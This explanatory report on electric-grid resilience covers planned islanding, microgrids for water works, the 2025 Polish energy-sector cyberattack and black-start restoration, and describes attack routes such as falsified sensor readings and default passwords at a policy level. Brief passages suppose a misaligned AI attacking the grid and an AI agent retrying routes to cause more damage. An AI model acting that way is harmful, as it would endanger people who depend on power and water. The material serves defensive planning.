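### Planned separations

The western United States has tried automatic splitting in real emergencies, with mixed results. In December 1982, high winds brought down two major transmission lines. A remedial action scheme, a set of automatic responses to a failure engineers have studied beforehand, should have split the Western Interconnection into two planned islands. But a communication channel worked only intermittently, which delayed the control signal, and the backup also failed because its settings didn't allow for such severe power flows. The grid broke into four islands instead, and more than 5 million people lost power.

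The western scheme did better on 2 July 1996. After a line in Idaho sagged into a tree and others tripped, relays separated the grid into the five islands that engineers had planned. About 2 million people still lost power, some for minutes and others for hours. Similar trouble began the next day, but an operator contained it without islanding by manually cutting off customers as voltage near Boise started to collapse. When operators can see the problem and have a minute to act, cutting some load early is better than splitting the grid.

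Peninsular Florida is well suited to a planned split because it borders the rest of the Eastern Interconnection on only one side. It has a remedial action scheme that separates it in a severe event such as a cascade. Stockton explains that engineers put the separation points where relays can reliably detect the conditions for a split.

The smoothest separations have happened when no cascade was under way. On 8 February 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the Russian-controlled grid they had belonged to since Soviet times. They ran as an island for about a day, then joined the continental European grid through Poland. They had prepared for years and installed synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that add inertia and support voltage without generating power. They also kept their cables to Finland and Sweden, which use direct current and so can carry power between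 grids that don't run in step.

Ukraine's separation was a harder test. Early on 24 February 2022, Ukraine cut its links to Russia and Belarus for a planned three-day trial. Russia invaded a few hours later. Instead of reconnecting, Ukraine ran as an island with Moldova until both joined the European grid on 16 March. So a large island can keep working for weeks in wartime. But Ukraine separated from a stable grid at a time it had chosen, and it had plenty of its own generation. Neither Ukraine nor the Baltic states had to separate during a cascade, so their success does not refute the investigators' objection from 2003.

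### Stockton's multistate islands

Stockton published the most detailed American plan in July 2026. He proposes 13 large islands in the 48 contiguous states, plus an area in the Mountain West whose boundaries he leaves to grid managers. The islands would normally stay part of their interconnections and separate only if an attack threatened to cause a cascade.

Most of the islands would follow the territory of an existing balancing authority. Its staff already know the local power plants, balance their output with demand every day and can order utilities to cut off customers. Only a few tie lines connect the territory to its neighbours. Unplanned islands lack these advantages because a cascade can leave parts of several control areas in one island with nobody clearly in charge.

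Some balancing authorities are too small to make a stable island. Gainesville's serves less than 2 percent as much load as Florida's largest, so Stockton would combine all ten on the peninsula. He would also merge small ones in the Carolinas, the Pacific Northwest and the Southwest. The staff of the combined authorities would need an agreed chain of command, shared control centres and practice working together. A former manager told him that the small authorities are "jealous of their autonomy" and would change their boundaries only in a dire emergency.

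The strongest argument for the islands is that they would use existing plants and lines, whereas microgrids, the small local grids that can run a hospital or a military base, usually need new generators. A multistate island would also contain the water works, fuel suppliers and telephone exchanges that a hospital depends on, and enough large generators to keep running if one failed. Nuclear plants, which shut down when the grid around them becomes unstable, might be able to stay in service. Any island that survived could send power to neighbours that had lost it, so they would not need a black start.

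PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, serves 67 million people, and a cascade could spread a long way inside an island that large. Stockton suggests that PJM and other very large operators prepare to divide further if necessary. But the District of Columbia, for example, can't be separated from Pennsylvania's power plants, because it consumes about 83 times as much energy as it produces.

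California would be the most difficult island. It imports more electricity than any state except Virginia, including hydropower from the Northwest and power from plants its utilities partly own in Arizona and Utah. These sources all lie outside the proposed boundary. Stockton expects California could never serve all its customers as an island. Extending the boundary to the distant plants would take generation from other islands and add long transmission lines along which a cascade could spread.

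Other regions may also run short of power as islands. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the industry's reliability standards, puts the Pacific Northwest, Texas and PJM's territory at high risk of shortfalls even while they are connected, largely because demand is growing faster than supply. Power from Canada would also stop if the island boundary followed the border. The trade is less than 1 percent of the two countries' generation, but operators on both sides use it to balance their grids.

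Many islands would also depend on natural gas from far outside their boundaries, and splitting the grid does not protect the pipelines that carry it. New England gets half of its electricity from gas but has few pipelines to bring it in. The southern part of the Midwest's grid and the northern part of PJM are better off because they have gas fields nearby and several pipelines. Stockton notes that the US military believes China could disrupt a gas pipeline for days or weeks with a cyberattack.

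The gas and electricity systems can also cause each other to fail. The National Academies list gas pumping stations among the first customers that utilities should reconnect after a blackout, because the stations maintain the gas pressure that power plants need. If an island's load-shedding plan cuts off an electrically driven pumping station, the island may lose more generation than it sheds in demand. Planners should find and exempt these stations before listing customers to disconnect.

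Texas gives some idea of how an islanded grid could fare, because its grid already runs almost as an island. In February 2021, severe cold disabled gas wells, pipelines and power plants across the state. Operators had to cut off huge numbers of customers to prevent a total collapse, even though their control systems worked and nobody was attacking the grid.

That experience supports the objection grid operators raised with Stockton. They regard interconnection as the main source of resilience, since a region that loses a power plant can draw on hundreds of others. They told him that splitting the grid would "throw these advantages out the window". Current US policy also favours more transmission between regions.

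Stockton largely agrees with them about ordinary emergencies. He wants operators to keep the interconnections together for as long as they can, and to form islands only when that effort is about to fail. The disagreement is over whether anyone can recognise that moment, and whether an attacker could cause so much damage at once that help from neighbours would no longer matter. The second point can't be settled from the historical record, since no attacker caused any of the big American cascades.

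Operators also worry about lawsuits, because islanding would deliberately cut off customers, some of whom might die. Industry staff described this as a "showstopping" problem. Under federal law, a utility that obeys an emergency order doesn't violate reliability rules, but that falls well short of protecting it from its customers' claims. Stockton wants Congress to provide that protection. He points to California, where the state's supreme court rejected a $2.5 billion lawsuit by customers of the utility PG&E, which had switched off power lines in 2019 to prevent wildfires.

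### When to separate

Waiting to split the grid until instruments show a collapse coming gives every other remedy a chance to work first, but it is hard to choose what to measure. Relays on the tie lines could open them when frequency falls below a set value, but Naumann warned that a cascade may start before frequency has dropped that far. Relays could instead respond to sharp swings in power or voltage, but they would have only a fraction of a second to distinguish a swing the grid will survive from one it won't. Phasor measurement units, sensors that take precisely timed readings across a wide area, might help with that. Stockton regards this as a subject for research and doubts that today's protection systems could make the distinction reliably.

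Neighbouring regions also have to agree on when to separate. If one region separates while the next still depends on its power, it may cause the collapse of a neighbour that could have recovered. NERC has found that the regional bodies overseeing the grid vary widely in how they judge whether a cascade will stop by itself.

An attacker could feed such a system false readings that look normal, which would keep the ties closed until the cascade had passed through them. Readings that falsely indicate a collapse could make a healthy grid split, disconnecting customers in every region that imports power. An attacker could also change the settings of digital relays without falsifying any data. Falsifying readings from a distance is much harder when a relay measures frequency at its own location and has no data connection. But such a relay can't detect conditions elsewhere, and an attacker who manipulates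 enough demand could still push the real frequency past its threshold.

Operators can instead split the grid when intelligence warns of an attack, before anything has gone wrong. Under the Federal Power Act, the US president can declare a grid security emergency when an attack is under way or imminent, and the energy secretary can then order operators to take protective measures. Operators then don't have to interpret a voltage swing, and they can calmly reduce tie-line flows and open the breakers at an agreed time, much as the Baltic states did.

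Stockton suggests issuing such orders in phases as the threat grows. Operators would first start more power plants, including coal units that need over 12 hours, and bring lines back from maintenance. Next they would confirm which ties to open and which customers to cut off, and prepare to run without their control computers. They would separate the grid only in the last phase. If the crisis eased, they could stop earlier with little harm done.

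A warning can arrive too late, or a president may hesitate to cut off millions of people for an attack that hasn't happened. China might also stage signs of an attack so that the United States disrupts its own electricity supply. More simply, an attacker could send operators a forged order, perhaps with a faked recording of an official's voice, or block a genuine one. A former regulator told Stockton he worried that a single social media post could split the entire grid. Operators need a way to check an order through a separate channel, and they need to have practised it. Talks between the Energy Department and the industry began soon after Congress created these powers in December 2015, but so far they have covered only restoring power, not separating the grid beforehand.

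A warning system built around a crisis with China might also miss other attackers. A misaligned AI or a criminal group could strike without troop movements or a diplomatic breakdown first. Intelligence agencies might notice preparations on computer networks, but those are a weaker reason to cut off a state's imports than a fleet leaving port.

Whether the government should order separation depends on how likely a collapse is without it. Ignoring reserves, customers in the region with 12,000 megawatts of demand and a 2,000-megawatt shortfall would lose 144 gigawatt-hours over three days as an island. If the region collapsed instead and crews restored it at a steady rate over three days, they would lose 432 gigawatt-hours. Counting only unserved energy, separation is worthwhile if the chance of a collapse without it is above one in three, assuming the island is certain to survive the attack.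 If the island has only an even chance of surviving, the chance of a collapse without separation has to be at least one in two.

A region that can generate enough power for itself loses little by separating, so it can do so on a much weaker warning. Giving every island the same threshold therefore makes little sense, although when a region separates early, the rest of the grid loses its exports. Separating is also worthwhile on weaker evidence if restoring power after a collapse would take weeks.

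Stockton recommends that the government order separation when there is warning of an attack, and that relays be able to split the grid if an attack comes as a surprise. This seems sensible as long as planners don't expect much from the relays. Events in 2003 suggest that relays would often act too late, and each additional automatic trigger gives an attacker another way to cause an unnecessary split.

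### Algorithms that choose where to cut

Engineers have published dozens of studies on how a computer could pick the islands' boundaries during an emergency. They usually model the grid as substations joined by lines and search for the best set of lines to cut. Generators that are swinging in step also have to stay in the same island, because generators that swing against each other soon trip.

Algorithms for choosing where to split a grid usually have one of two goals. Some minimise the imbalance between generation and demand inside each island, which keeps load shedding small. Others minimise the total power flowing on the lines they cut, which disturbs the grid less. These goals can conflict. Suppose one boundary crosses a line bringing in 900 megawatts and another taking out 900. The island would be balanced, but the cut would interrupt 1,800 megawatts of flow. A different boundary crosses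 a single line that brings in 300 megawatts. Operators would have to shed 300 megawatts of demand in that island, but far less power would shift onto the remaining lines.

The number of possible cuts grows very quickly with the size of the grid. A model with 39 points can be divided into two groups in about 275 billion ways, before ruling out those that leave a group in disconnected pieces. Researchers therefore use shortcuts. Spectral clustering quickly finds groups of points with weak links between them, but it may miss the best cut. Mixed-integer programming, which describes the choice as a set of yes-or-no decisions, takes longer but can find the best answer to a simplified version of the problem.

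The standard test cases are a 39-point model of New England and a 118-point model based on part of the Midwest in the 1960s, while the United States has more than 55,000 substations. Good results on a small model show that the method works in principle, but they are weak evidence that it would finish in time on a real interconnection or that every breaker would operate as commanded.

These studies generally assume that no one has tampered with the measurements. They may allow for noise or a missing sensor, but an attacker could choose false values that produce a bad cut. In the example region, suppose the attacker makes 9,000 megawatts of generation look like 10,000. The algorithm then sheds only 2,000 megawatts of load and opens the ties, leaving the island 1,000 megawatts short. With H at 4 seconds, frequency falls to 59.3 hertz in about 0.84 seconds. Load-shedding relays that take their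 own readings could still save the island if the attacker hasn't compromised them too.

Fixed boundaries such as Stockton's avoid part of this problem because engineers can choose them in peacetime, when they have time to check the data. But an attacker can study the boundaries just as carefully, and Chinese researchers have already published work on separating islands and keeping them stable.

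## Keeping essential services running on microgrids

A hospital or water works that can't count on the surrounding grid can prepare a microgrid, a group of loads and generators that can disconnect from the grid and run alone. A microgrid may cover one building or a whole military base. Its owner can disconnect it without waiting for a government order or a neighbour's consent, but has to provide the generators, fuel and staff.

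### Leaving the grid and coming back

Most microgrids connect to the utility's grid at a single point, where a relay measures voltage and frequency. If either stays outside its limits for longer than a preset time, the relay opens a breaker that disconnects the microgrid. Staff can also disconnect it in advance. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Power Resilience Guide for Water and Wastewater Utilities* (2023) suggests that these utilities consider doing so before a major hurricane if they have enough fuel.

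A site that relies on a large diesel or gas generator typically loses power for seven to ten seconds while the engine starts. A battery can take over without a noticeable gap, but only if it has a grid-forming inverter, which produces its own voltage wave. Grid-following inverters push current in step with the wave already on the grid, so they stop when the grid goes dead. This is why most homes with solar panels lose power in a blackout, even in full sun. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *UNIFI Consortium*, some of a solar network's inverters can form the wave while the rest follow it, with no conventional generator running.

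Several batteries can share the load without exchanging any data, through a rule called droop. Each inverter lowers its frequency slightly as its output rises, for example:

frequency = 60 − 0.6 × (output ÷ maximum output)

Suppose a 2-megawatt battery and a 3-megawatt battery both follow this rule and together serve 2.5 megawatts. They have to run at the same frequency, so each must supply the same fraction of its maximum output. They settle at 1 and 1.5 megawatts, with the frequency at 59.7 hertz. A slower central controller then brings the frequency back to 60 hertz. If an attacker merely knocked out that controller, the batteries could keep sharing the load at a slightly low frequency.

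A microgrid has even less inertia than a multistate island, so it has to shed load even faster when demand exceeds supply. Motors can also be hard to start on a microgrid. According to *Black Start*, a page by the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a motor can draw several times its normal current for a moment after it starts, which may be more than typical inverters can supply. A water works consists largely of pumps, so its operators may have to start them one at a time or buy a larger inverter than the running load requires.

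According to EEPower, frequency suddenly dropped on an ocean island with several solar-and-battery plants. The batteries responded within 50 milliseconds, stopped the fall within 1.5 seconds and restored 60 hertz within a minute. During that minute, however, voltage and frequency oscillated about 20 times a second, and around 3 percent of customers lost power. The batteries had enough power, but several of the plants had grid-following inverters, whose controls caused the trouble.

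Grid-forming inverters are nearly mature. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grid-Forming Inverters*, updated in March 2026, rates them 8 out of 9 for readiness but cautions that a black start takes additional design work. Much existing equipment can't form a grid. In August 2025, every inverter on the Texas grid was grid-following, according to Henry's *Grid Forming Inverters*.

pv magazine USA (2025) reported that in September 2025 the Texas grid operator was considering whether to require new batteries to be grid-forming. Not every battery is grid-forming, so an owner who buys one for emergencies should check that it can run the site with the utility's line disconnected.

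A microgrid rejoins the grid the same way a larger island does. *Grid-Aware Islanding and Resynchronisation of AC/DC Microgrids* describes a 2024 experiment in which the microgrid and the grid were 150 degrees apart, at almost opposite points in the cycle. A controller adjusted the inverter's frequency until the two lined up, and only then allowed the switch to close. If their frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, they take about four seconds to line up from 150 degrees apart.

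### Planning for three days or thirty

Planning starts with a list of the equipment that has to keep running. At a waterworks, that means the treatment process and the main pumping stations, but probably not the offices. Putting the essential equipment on its own circuits lets the generator power it without powering everything else.

The generators must cover the largest load that will run at once, plus the surge when motors start. EPA recommends two smaller generators over a single large one, since both are unlikely to fail together. The owner also needs spare capacity during maintenance, because engines typically need new oil and filters after every ten days of continuous running.

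Choosing how many days to cover is harder. Many water utilities that are ready for an outage of two or three days couldn't keep up full operations for a week. Planners use the term "black sky" for an outage of at least 30 days across several states, and they include cyberattacks among the possible causes.

Diesel generators are powerful and widely available, but they need fuel deliveries, and stored diesel deteriorates. Gas generators don't need deliveries as long as the pipeline works. Houston chose gas for a 30-megawatt microgrid at a water plant, and EPA writes that the microgrid should be able to run indefinitely. That seems optimistic, because cold weather disabled gas wells and pipelines in Texas in 2021. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, but they take up a lot of land and produce little in bad weather.

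Finally, staff should open the breaker and run the site on its own, ideally for a day or more. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, many generators failed after 24 to 48 hours because their owners hadn't exercised and maintained them properly. A ten-minute test wouldn't have revealed those failures. Disconnecting the site can also show that a pump's controls depend on an office server missing from the list.

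### A water works with a 5-megawatt load

The US Army Corps of Engineers estimates diesel use at 0.07 gallons an hour for each kilowatt of generator capacity. At that rate, generators totaling 5 megawatts would burn 8,400 gallons a day, roughly a full tanker truck.

| Length of outage | Electricity needed | Diesel needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 360 megawatt-hours | 25,200 gallons | 72 hours |
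| 9 days | 1,080 megawatt-hours | 75,600 gallons | 216 hours |
| 30 days | 3,600 megawatt-hours | 252,000 gallons | 720 hours |

Manufacturers typically rate standby generators for no more than 200 hours a year, which is shorter than the nine-day outage. A works that plans for 30 days needs prime-power generators, which cost more but can run for long periods.

Stockton writes that some water systems store enough diesel for seven to nine days. The figure comes from one utility manager quoted by EPA, who recommends storing enough to run a generator at 70 percent load for five days and finds that this supply usually lasts seven to nine. For the works in this example, that would be 29,400 gallons, which would last only three and a half days if the load is 5 megawatts.

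Solar power could in principle replace the diesel. A 5-megawatt solar array at a wastewater plant in State College, Pennsylvania, was expected to produce 7,845 megawatt-hours in its first year, or about 21.5 megawatt-hours a day. The water works uses 120 megawatt-hours a day, so it would need around 28 megawatts of panels, covering well over a hundred acres. If the panels carried the load for eight hours a day, the battery would have to hold 80 megawatt-hours for the other sixteen, and another 120 for each day without sun. December output might be half the yearly average, in which case the array would have to be twice as large.

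Combining solar power with diesel is more practical. Adding a 5-megawatt solar array to the diesel generators would save about 45,000 gallons of fuel over 30 days. Cutting demand saves far more. During Sandy, the water utility in New Brunswick, New Jersey, switched from membrane filters to gravity filters, which cut its fuel use by two-thirds and kept it running for six extra days. (EPA says fuel use fell from 120,000 gallons a day to 40,000, but these figures look too high for a city water works, since the Corps's rule would imply more than 70 megawatts of generators.) If the water works in the example also cut its load by two-thirds, and had the 5-megawatt array and a battery to store the midday surplus, it would need about 39,000 gallons for 30 days instead of 252,000.

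### How microgrids and generators have performed

The Bay Park sewage plant on Long Island is the best example of a very long outage. Sandy's floods damaged systems that the plant's own power station relied on, leaving the plant without primary power for more than a year. It ran on two groups of diesel generators, each group with 3 megawatts of capacity and 5,000 gallons of fuel storage. Fuel trucks had to come every 24 hours, which matches the Corps's rule almost exactly. The plant later replaced its 2-megawatt generators with pairs of 1-megawatt ones to make servicing easier, and eventually switched to gas to meet air quality rules.

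So a large plant can run for a year on backup power if someone delivers fuel every day. The roads around Bay Park were passable within a week of the storm, and most of the country still had electricity to refine and pump fuel. Neither condition would be certain after an attack on a whole interconnection.

In the same storm, a sewage plant in Bergen County, New Jersey, ran for 24 hours on a 2.8-megawatt system that burns gas from the plant's sewage, and it kept supplying cooling water to the power plant next door. When California utilities shut off lines to prevent wildfires in 2019, a solar microgrid kept the Blue Lake Rancheria tribe's main campus open. Residents charged phones there, and the microgrid helped to power the local water and sewage systems. The tribe's gas station, which supplied emergency vehicles, ran on a diesel generator.

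Military bases have also used their microgrids in an emergency. During a heat wave in August 2020, California officials worked with the Navy and Marine Corps to activate several of them, according to Stockton. These cases show that microgrids can separate from the grid and carry their loads for hours or days. They provide little evidence about running for weeks without resupply, and nobody was attacking the controls during them.

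### How many sites microgrids could cover

The United States has more than 148,000 public water systems but only about 700 microgrids, in large part because microgrids are expensive. *Phase I Microgrid Cost Study* (Giraldez, Flores-Espino and colleagues, 2018) collected cost figures for 80 American microgrids. The average was $2.1 million per megawatt for community microgrids, $3.3 million for campuses and institutions, and $4.1 million for commercial and industrial sites. At those prices, a microgrid for the 5-megawatt water works would cost between $10 million and $20 million.

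Stockton uses the commercial average to estimate that the generators alone for a 50-megawatt industrial microgrid would cost about $200 million. That is probably too high, because the average covers the whole microgrid, and engineering, construction and permits made up a large share of the cost of commercial and utility projects. All but one of the commercial projects were also smaller than 3 megawatts, and Giraldez and colleagues found signs that larger projects cost less per megawatt. Large microgrids are still expensive. A $100 million plan for one covering two to three square miles of downtown Cleveland was never built.

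A rough calculation suggests that the United States could afford microgrids for the most important tenth of its water systems, although Stockton considers them prohibitively expensive for even a small fraction. Drinking water and municipal wastewater use about 1.8 percent of US electricity, an average of some 8,200 megawatts. At $2 million to $4 million per megawatt, covering all of it would cost $16 billion to $33 billion. Peak demand, spare generators and the need for thousands of tiny projects could multiply that several times. Stockton's argument is stronger when he adds hospitals, ports, telephone exchanges and everything else that people need in a long blackout.

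Fuel may be a tighter limit than money. A thousand sites the size of the example would burn 8.4 million gallons of diesel a day, close to a thousand tanker loads. Stockton acknowledges that no data exist on how many customers delivery fleets could serve at once, but probably few companies have enough trucks for all their customers. Deliveries would also be harder because traffic lights would be out and suppliers would need backup power to pump fuel into the trucks.

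A microgrid's owner also depends on people and services outside the site. Most military bases get their water and sewage service from the surrounding community, and many of their staff live there. A sewage plant in Massachusetts can run on its own generators, but the pumping stations that send it sewage still need diesel. A hospital with electricity but no water would soon have to move its patients.

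### Joining microgrids together

Operators could ease these limits by connecting neighbouring microgrids after a blackout, so that a site with spare power can supply one that is short. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) describes how this might work. A grid-forming source first energises a small area. Operators then extend that area one switch at a time, connect solar plants with grid-following inverters, and join several such areas into a larger island.

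Each step can upset the balance. When power returns to a street, refrigerators, heaters and pumps may all start at once and draw much more electricity than usual. *Autonomous and Distributed Synchronization and Restoration of an Islanded Network of Microgrids* (2025) cites findings that even small differences in voltage, frequency or timing between two microgrids can make them unstable when joined. Stockton expects automated schemes for connecting scattered generators to critical loads to be still years away.

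Former defence officials Franklin Kramer and Robert Butler and their co-author Melanie Teplinsky propose a larger unit, the regional resilience district. It would surround an important port or group of bases and include the water works and other services that they need from outside their fences. Stockton doubts that such a district could disconnect cleanly from the grid or supply its own power, for the reasons that led him to reject an island around Norfolk. He also asks who would have the authority to run it. A district would have to create the control rooms and legal powers that a balancing authority already has.

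His objections are convincing for a district that has to supply every customer in a big city, but weaker for a district that supplies only a few dozen critical sites and leaves everyone else disconnected. Supplying only those sites requires switches on many local lines and a public willing to accept the choice.

### The attack on Poland's wind, solar and heat plants

Hundreds of small generators should be harder to knock out with bombs or drones than one large power plant, because an attacker has to hit each site. They have less of an advantage against a cyberattack.

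On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a factory and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The national computer emergency team's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (CERT Polska, 2026) compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

At the farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each site to the grid. Each substation had a firewall that accepted logins from the internet with only a password, and much of the equipment behind it still had the manufacturer's default passwords. The attackers corrupted the software of the controllers that pass readings and commands between the farm and the grid operator, so that some restarted endlessly and others stopped working. They wiped some of the computers that local staff use to monitor the substation, and in two cases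 they also disabled protective relays. To slow the repair, they reset communication devices and gave them unreachable addresses.

Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating because they could run without the damaged controllers. The attackers had enough access that they might have stopped production too. CERT Polska reports that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. If the farms had been producing an average of 20 megawatts each, the total would have been 600 megawatts, less than the output of one large power plant.

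The larger heat plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network months before the attack, stealing passwords and studying its industrial systems. When the attackers launched software to destroy the plant's data, security software on its computers blocked it.

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska took more than three months to work out that the attackers had entered through a wind farm (*Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, 2026). Both sites connected to the grid operator over a private mobile data network, and its configuration also let the two sites reach each other. From 18 December the attackers used this link to explore the plant's control network. On 29 December they stopped three industrial controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down the steam turbine and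 a water treatment system.

Staff thought at first that a contractor had made a mistake. They began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, and the attackers stayed until after 10. The staff reset the controllers and restored their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or power. Without the backups, the outage would probably have lasted much longer.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The security companies ESET and Dragos had earlier attributed it to a different group, Sandworm, with moderate confidence.

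The power stayed on partly because the targets were small and the defences worked at the larger heat plant. The attackers' tools were also rather rigid. At the farms, if an attack on one device failed, the program didn't try the next devices in that part of the network. Where someone had changed the default password on a monitoring computer, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer survived. An AI agent that looked for another route after each failure would probably have done more damage, but the 30 farms would have been no more important to the national grid.

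### Shared weaknesses in small generators

Thirty farms with the same default passwords are almost a single target for a cyberattack, so the number of different designs and passwords matters more than the number of sites. A hundred thousand home batteries of 10 kilowatts each add up to 1,000 megawatts, and if one manufacturer's cloud service controls them all, an intruder in that service could switch them off together.

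Small generators are lightly regulated. NERC's mandatory security standards apply to the bulk power system, which excludes local distribution, where most microgrids connect. Detailed rules can also miss the weak point. The Polish grid operator required wind farms to send it data over a simple serial link that is hard to misuse, and the wind farm complied. But no rule covered the management page of the mobile router on the same link, and the attackers used that router to reach the heat plant.

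Some equipment may have connections that its owner doesn't know about. In August 2025 the US Department of Transportation warned of undocumented cellular radios in batteries that power highway equipment, according to Stockton. A water works could unplug every known data cable and still have a battery that an outsider could reach by radio. The same concern applies to the inverters that most surveyed utilities buy from companies with ties to the Chinese state.

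Water utilities face a related choice with variable-speed pump drives. EPA recommends them because they save energy, which makes stored fuel last longer, but warns that many newer models let the vendor connect remotely. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the attackers reached the management pages of two such drives, and CERT Polska could not determine what they did there.

An owner can reduce these risks without giving up solar panels and batteries. The microgrid should be able to start, share load and protect itself using only local measurements, with the vendor's connection switched off. At least one generator should come from a different maker and have controls that staff can work by hand. A diesel engine with a manual starter is crude, but it would serve as a backup because it can't be turned off through a cloud service.

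## Restarting a dead grid from black-start units

Most power plants need electricity before they can produce any. A coal plant has to run conveyors, fans and water pumps before its boiler makes steam, and a large gas turbine needs a motor to spin it up to speed. This power normally comes from the grid. After a total blackout, operators depend on black-start units, the few plants that can start without grid power. Many are hydroelectric plants, which need only enough power to open the water gates and magnetise the generator. Others are gas turbines with a diesel engine or battery to start them.

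If a neighbouring area still has power, operators usually begin at the border and work inwards, which is faster and is called outside-in restoration. The National Academies note that there is almost always a working area next to a blacked-out one. An attack that brought down a whole interconnection might leave no outside source of power except a few direct-current links to other grids.

### The order of a restart

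Operators begin by confirming which parts of the grid have lost power. Zeros on their screens can mean that the grid has collapsed or only that the data link has failed, so they telephone power plants and neighbouring control rooms. They also look for islands that are still running, because these are better starting points than any black-start unit.

Next they open breakers across the dead grid. If the breakers stayed closed, the first generator to start would be connected to every home and factory in the region and would trip at once. Substation breakers and relays run on batteries while the grid is down. The batteries often last about eight hours, so after a long delay crews may have to go out and operate breakers by hand.

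Staff then start the black-start unit, and operators connect it to the next power plant along a planned route called the cranking path. They keep nearly all customers disconnected from this route. When power arrives, the second plant's staff start its pumps and fans. A gas turbine may be generating within half an hour, but a large steam plant that has gone cold can take most of a day.

Nuclear plants also come early in the order, although they can't help with the restart. According to the National Academies, if no neighbouring grid has power, black-start units have to supply nuclear plants for a safe shutdown before they supply other power stations. A reactor that has shut down suddenly usually stays off for a day or more, partly because xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in its fuel.

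Once the second plant is running, operators reconnect customers in blocks. They do this partly to give the generator enough load, since a steam plant can't run steadily at very low output. The first homes to get power back may therefore be in a suburb that happens to be nearby and the right size.

The growing island supplies start-up power to more plants, while other islands grow around other black-start units. Operators join the islands by matching their voltage, frequency and timing, as they would after a planned split. They also have to agree which plant will control the frequency of the combined island, because two plants that both correct it can work against each other.

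### A 60-megawatt plant restarts a 500-megawatt one

Suppose a 60-megawatt hydro unit has to start a 500-megawatt coal plant. Steam plants typically use 5 to 10 percent of their output to run their own equipment. At 7 percent, the coal plant needs 35 megawatts, which the hydro unit can supply with 25 to spare.

Starting the motors strains the hydro unit more than running them does. A 5-megawatt pump motor may draw six times its normal current for several seconds, nearly half of what the hydro unit can deliver. This lowers the voltage, and if it drops too far, motors already running may stall. Staff therefore start the big motors one at a time, as on a microgrid.

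With both plants running, the island has 560 megawatts of generating capacity. PJM's restoration manual limits each new block of customers to about 5 percent of running capacity, which here is 28 megawatts, or the average use of about 23,000 American homes.

The limit gives governors time to start responding before frequency falls too far. If the inertia constant is 4 seconds, the earlier formula gives a fall of 0.05 × 60 ÷ 8 = 0.375 hertz per second when a 5 percent block connects, so frequency would take 1.3 seconds to drop from 60 to 59.5 hertz. Governors stop the fall but don't fully correct it. With a common setting, each 5 percent block leaves frequency 0.15 hertz lower, so three blocks in a row would bring it down to 59.55 hertz. Operators have to raise the generators' output between blocks to bring frequency back to 60 hertz.

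| Plants running | Capacity | Largest block | Blocks to reconnect 400 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro unit only | 60 megawatts | 3 megawatts | Not enough capacity |
| Hydro unit and 1 large plant | 560 megawatts | 28 megawatts | 15 |
| Hydro unit and 3 large plants | 1,560 megawatts | 78 megawatts | 6 |
| Hydro unit and 10 large plants | 5,060 megawatts | 253 megawatts | 2 |

A restart speeds up because operators can connect larger blocks as more capacity comes online, and because each new plant can start several more. After reconnecting 400 megawatts of customers, the island in the example has 160 megawatts left. The coal plant uses 35 of those, and the other 125 would start three more plants of the same size. If operators connect a block every five minutes, the first 400 megawatts take an hour and a quarter. With ten large plants running, another 400 could take ten minutes.

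This also means an early failure delays the restart much more than its size suggests. If the hydro unit fails to start, the region loses only 60 megawatts of capacity, but every plant that depends on it has to wait for power from somewhere else.

### What can bring the island down again

High voltage becomes a danger as soon as operators connect the first line. A lightly loaded line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage, and normally enough generators and customers are connected to absorb it. A 500-kilovolt line produces about 1.8 megavars (the unit for reactive power) per mile, or 90 megavars over 50 miles. The hydro unit in the example could absorb perhaps 20 to 25. The same length of 230-kilovolt line produces about 15 megavars, so planners often choose a lower-voltage cranking path even though it carries less power. Operators can also connect reactors, which are large coils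 that absorb reactive power.

Transformers draw a surge of current when operators energise them, which may trip relays that protect against short circuits. Relays set for a strong grid may also fail to detect a real short circuit, because a few small generators can't push much current into it.

The surge in demand when customers get their power back is a bigger problem here than on a microgrid. After several hours without power, a neighbourhood may draw two or three times its usual load for the first half hour. If operators expect twice the usual demand, a 28-megawatt block can include only customers who together normally use 14 megawatts, which halves the speed of the restart.

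Rooftop solar panels cause the reverse problem. They switch back on automatically a few minutes after power returns, and operators usually can't see or stop them. On a sunny afternoon, a street that operators connected to add load may soon send power back into the grid, which raises the frequency.

These disturbances would matter little on a full-sized grid, but a newly restarted island has little inertia and few generators. If one of three plants trips, the island loses about a third of its supply at once. Load shedding may not act fast enough to prevent a collapse, in which case operators have to start again from nothing.

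### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost all their power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The blackout cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). A panel of 49 experts investigated for almost a year, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, on the website of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The table shows the restoration in Central European time.

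| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | Power from France reaches Spain over a first high-voltage line |
| 13:04 | The link between Morocco and Spain comes back |
| By 13:30 | Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts |
| 13:35 | A second line from France, near the Mediterranean coast, comes back |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 | The first black-start plant in Portugal starts successfully |
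| 17:26 | The second Portuguese plant starts |
| 18:36 | Portugal receives power from Spain |
| 19:37 | Spain has a fifth of its demand and 45 percent of its substations back |
| 21:35 | A stronger line connects Spain to southern Portugal |
| 00:22 | Portugal has its whole transmission grid back |
| 04:00 | Spain has its whole transmission grid back |
| 07:00 | Spain has 99.95 percent of its demand back |

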